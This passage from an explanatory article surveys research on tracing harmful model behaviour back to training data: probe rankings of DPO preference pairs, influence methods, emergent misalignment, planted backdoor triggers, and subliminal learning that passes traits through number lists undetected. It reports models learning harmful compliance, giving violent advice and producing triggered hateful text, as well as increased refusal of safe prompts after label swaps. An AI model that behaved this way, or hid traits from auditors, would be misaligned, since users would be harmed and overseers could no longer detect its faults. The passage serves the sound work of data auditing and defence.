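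The method represents each preference pair the same way, by subtracting the rejected response's activation from the accepted one's, and ranks the pairs by cosine similarity to $v$. A pair scores highly if its accepted response differs from its rejected one in much the same way as the new behaviour differs from the old.

As a check, they added the probe to the earlier model's activations while it answered. This raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction but had little effect on other requests, so the probe represents this fault rather than harm in general.

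### Removing and swapping pairs

The researchers compared the probe with a version of LESS, the gradient method, and with GPT-5-mini, which rated how much more toxic each accepted response was than the rejected one. They removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the start each time. These are the rates of harmful answers afterwards, compared with 7.6% for the original data:

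| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| LESS | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 3.7% |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut the fault by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Those are the best results in the table, but they involve changing 8% of the dataset. Removing only 3,000 pairs selected by GPT-5-mini cut the fault by 54%. LESS also beat the probe at that size, and beat it by a wide margin when the researchers swapped 12,000 pairs. A developer who wants to change as little data as possible would do better with GPT-5-mini or LESS.

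Some of these differences may be due to chance. Removing pairs at random should have almost no effect, yet the three random runs range from 6.7% to 8.2%. The published margins of error, mostly under half a point, cover differences between test prompts but not between training runs. The gap between the probe's 2.9% and the 3.1% that LESS achieved with fewer removals is therefore too small to show which method works better. Swapping 30,000 random pairs cut the fault by about 35%, so the choice of pairs doesn't account for the full 78% reduction.

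LESS performed worse when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs instead of 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients become noisy for examples that are less like the query. LESS may also have begun to remove pairs that teach refusal, since it had ranked refusals highly in Jiao and colleagues' tests.

Most of the top-ranked pairs seem to have the wrong label, since the accepted response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. But "harmful" is broad here, and one of the probe's top five pairs has a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. A pair at the other end of the ranking has an accepted response that refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Swapping labels in bulk could therefore make a model overcautious. The share of safe prompts that the model refused rose from 6.8% to 11.2% after the largest swap, compared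 with 9.2% after the largest removal. Swapping also lowered its maths score from 72.5% to 68.2%. Swapping random pairs lowered the score too, but removal had no clear effect on it.

The researchers also used the ranking to trace responses to the models that had written them. They tried a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. They then found the four models whose accepted responses appeared most often in this variant's top 3,000, relative to their total, and deleted every pair with a response from any of them. This cut the fault by 85%, more than any other change, without lowering the maths score. It was also a much larger deletion. Those four models wrote the accepted response in about 93,000 pairs, so it removed at least a quarter of the dataset.

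### What the probe costs

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. Goodfire says the probe costs a tenth as much as the alternatives "once trained", so that comparison excludes the cost of training it.

To find the 150 requests, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates. For each candidate, they sampled 100 answers with a formatting instruction and 100 without from each of two models, the earlier model and the DPO model, and had GPT-5-mini score them. That comes to 3.2 million answers, over four times the 757,000 responses in the training data. At the same price per answer, scoring them would have cost about $2,100. This cost also applies to LESS, which used the same 150 requests, but not to the GPT-5-mini ranking, which doesn't need them.

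For a single well-understood fault, asking a language model to read the data may be the cheapest option overall. Probing becomes cheaper when an auditor checks for several faults, because the activations of the training pairs don't depend on the fault. Once they are saved, testing a second probe on the entire dataset costs almost nothing. A less exhaustive search for example requests would also lower the cost of probing.

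### From influence to a projection

Xiao and Aranguri justify their method mainly by its results. Kowal and colleagues simplify influence functions to give a mathematical reason why projections might find influential examples.

Kowal and colleagues replace the loss on the query text with the strength of a concept. If $a(q)$ is the activation when the model reads the query $q$, the concept's strength is $f_v(q)=v^{\top}a(q)$, and the influence of a training example $z$ on it is

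$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

They call this Concept Influence. (Their published formula leaves out the minus sign. With it, a positive score means that the example strengthens the concept.)

Both gradients pass through the activations. Let the Jacobian $J(x)$ be the table of how much each number in the activation changes with each parameter. By the chain rule,

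$$\nabla_\theta f_v(q)=J(q)^{\top}v,\qquad \nabla_\theta L(z)=J(z)^{\top}\nabla_a L(z),$$

and substituting these gives

$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-v^{\top}J(q)\,H^{-1}J(z)^{\top}\nabla_a L(z).$$

Now come the simplifications. Replacing the Hessian $H$ with the identity matrix removes the most expensive part. Replacing the product $J(q)J(z)^{\top}$ with the identity matrix as well leaves

$$\mathcal I_v(z)\approx-v^{\top}\nabla_a L(z).$$

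The query has disappeared, so one calculation per example is enough. What remains, $-\nabla_a L(z)$, is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activation for the training answer $y$ and the activation for the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal I_v(z)\approx v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

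Chen and colleagues used this score for persona vectors. Dropping the model's own answer from it leaves the plain projection $v^{\top}a(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter.

The derivation shows how the methods are related, but not that the simple ones are accurate. The identity matrices are used for speed, and the real matrices they replace may not resemble them. In practice, the projections' scores correlated only weakly with those of ordinary influence functions. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether a projection finds the right examples.

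Both projection methods are much faster than the influence methods. For 1,000 examples, the plain projection took 57 seconds and the difference between projections took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions and 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. The last two figures don't include the time to approximate the Hessian. At that rate, the plain projection could score a million examples in about 16 hours.

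### Retraining on emergent misalignment data

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on data that causes emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code may give violent advice about revenge.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: biased political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of the examples in each dataset were bad and half were good. The team then ranked the examples by each method, retrained on different portions, and had a language model rate how evil or flattering the results were, from 0 to 100.

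Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for the evil trait in the Qwen model. Removing the examples it ranked highest lowered the model's evil score, and training on only those examples raised it. Training on the full insecure code dataset produced an evil score of only about 1, but training on a small, highly ranked part of it produced a score about ten times as high. An auditor who saw only the score for the full dataset might have considered the data safe.

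The projections did well when the training data resembled the trait, as the political opinions and medical advice did. They were less reliable on the maths mistakes, where the plain projection sometimes failed entirely. This makes sense because an answer that multiplies where it should divide doesn't read as evil, even if training on it makes a model worse. A language model that checks the arithmetic might be more useful there.

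No method was best in every test. The difference between projections did best for flattery in Qwen on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the projection of the model's own answers helped because the model already flattered users somewhat. On Llama, the methods based on a probe generally beat ordinary influence functions, but the insecure code didn't make Llama misbehave at all.

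Concept Influence also seems less prone to selecting training examples just because they share words with the model's answer. One query asked about revenge, and the fine-tuned model's answer mentioned identity checks and speech laws along with violence. When the researchers used SAE features to group the influential examples, ordinary influence functions favoured groups about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence favoured groups about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

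All four datasets are artificial, and half of each is bad data, so the researchers also used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all of its English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the plain projection ranked safest produced the same instruction score, 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Training on less data lowers the evil score anyway, but the plain projection also had better overall results than the other ways of choosing data that were tested. The method that needs the least computation can therefore be good enough when the fault is visible in the text.

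### Faults without a probe

A probe measures only the property it was built for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two collections of text that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. Flattery was the only trait that separated the collections on every fact. The paper points out that this kind of screen can't flag a dataset whose fault nobody anticipated, which is the case that matters most in practice.

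Activation differences can still help an auditor look for unknown faults. Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from real chatbot conversations and compared the answers from before and after DPO. They measured how similar each change was to each preference pair in a random set, then clustered the results. One cluster linked longer replies to greetings with pairs whose accepted response was the wordier one. Another linked new uses of bold type to heavily formatted responses, and a third linked harmful answers to pairs that rewarded compliance. Nobody had to name these changes beforehand, but a person had to read the clusters to identify them.

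The paper credits this clustering with revealing the OLMo 2 fault, but the researchers explain in Goodfire's post that they first noticed it because many prompts in the conversations had the same unusual format. They don't claim that clustering alone would have found it again. Their result on Olmo 3 is better evidence for the method. A cluster pointed to harmful role-play, and on its prompts the rate of harmful answers rose from 39% before DPO to 70% after. The clustering had selected prompts on which the model changed, so the increase over all role-play requests is probably smaller.

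Kowal and colleagues tried something similar with planted examples. They trained a tiny story-writing model to produce hateful text after a trigger, then used relatives of SAEs called crosscoders to find features that appeared only after this training. Ranking examples by their influence on the new features separated planted examples from clean ones well (an AUPRC of 0.95), without any information about the trigger. But half of the examples were planted, so a random ranking would have scored 0.5. Souly and colleagues hid only 250 documents in an entire pretraining corpus, which is a far smaller share.

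### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Some data has a fault that neither a reader nor a probe can detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that might refer to owls and fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on what was left. The copy came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, and they also found it with computer code and written-out reasoning.

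The effect occurs mainly when the model that writes the data (the teacher) and the one that learns from it (the student) start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues had language models inspect the data, but the models couldn't identify the trait, even with thousands of examples in the prompt.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether a probe could detect a teacher model's favourite animal from the number lists it generated. They gave the teacher this trait by steering, which means adding a direction for the animal to its activations. An unmodified model then read 512 lists from the steered teacher and 512 from an unbiased one. Its average activations for the two sets did not differ along the animal's direction in either model tested, Gemma 2B or Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that a probe could not detect the trait.

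Gradients did somewhat better. For steered teachers, the average gradient pointed partly in the animal's direction, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. For instructed teachers, neither activations nor gradients were useful. Even the partial success required already having the right direction to compare with, and Hadley and Gultepe write that they would otherwise have been unlikely to identify the trait.

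A likely reason is that an activation reflects what a text is about, here numbers, while a gradient reflects how training on the text would change the model, and so can contain information that the activation lacks. Hadley and Gultepe also found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that the trait is passed on through accidental connections inside the model. If so, data from a teacher that loves lions needn't resemble data from one that loves tigers, and an auditor can't learn to recognise a family of traits from a few examples.

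Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, are more inclined to think the process is simple. They found that an instruction to love cats shifts a teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same direction. They detected a weak gradient signal even though their teacher had received an instruction, which seems to contradict Hadley and Gultepe. But the studies used different models, and Blank and colleagues also calculated the direction from the teacher's instruction, which an auditor with only a list of numbers doesn't have.

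The danger may be limited in practice. Blank and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained all of a model's parameters. The effect also didn't appear for traits that steering couldn't produce in the original model. According to earlier work that Hadley and Gultepe cite, shuffling the numbers removes the signal, and so does paraphrasing. But the paraphrasing model must not have the trait itself, because Blank and colleagues found that a biased teacher can also pass on its preference through paraphrases.

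Auditors can also examine the student after training. Hadley and Gultepe cite research by Minder and colleagues that exposed the trait by comparing a model's activations before and after subliminal training. In Hadley and Gultepe's own experiments, the average change in students of steered teachers corresponded to words such as "cats" and "eagle", while the change in students of instructed teachers was much harder to interpret.
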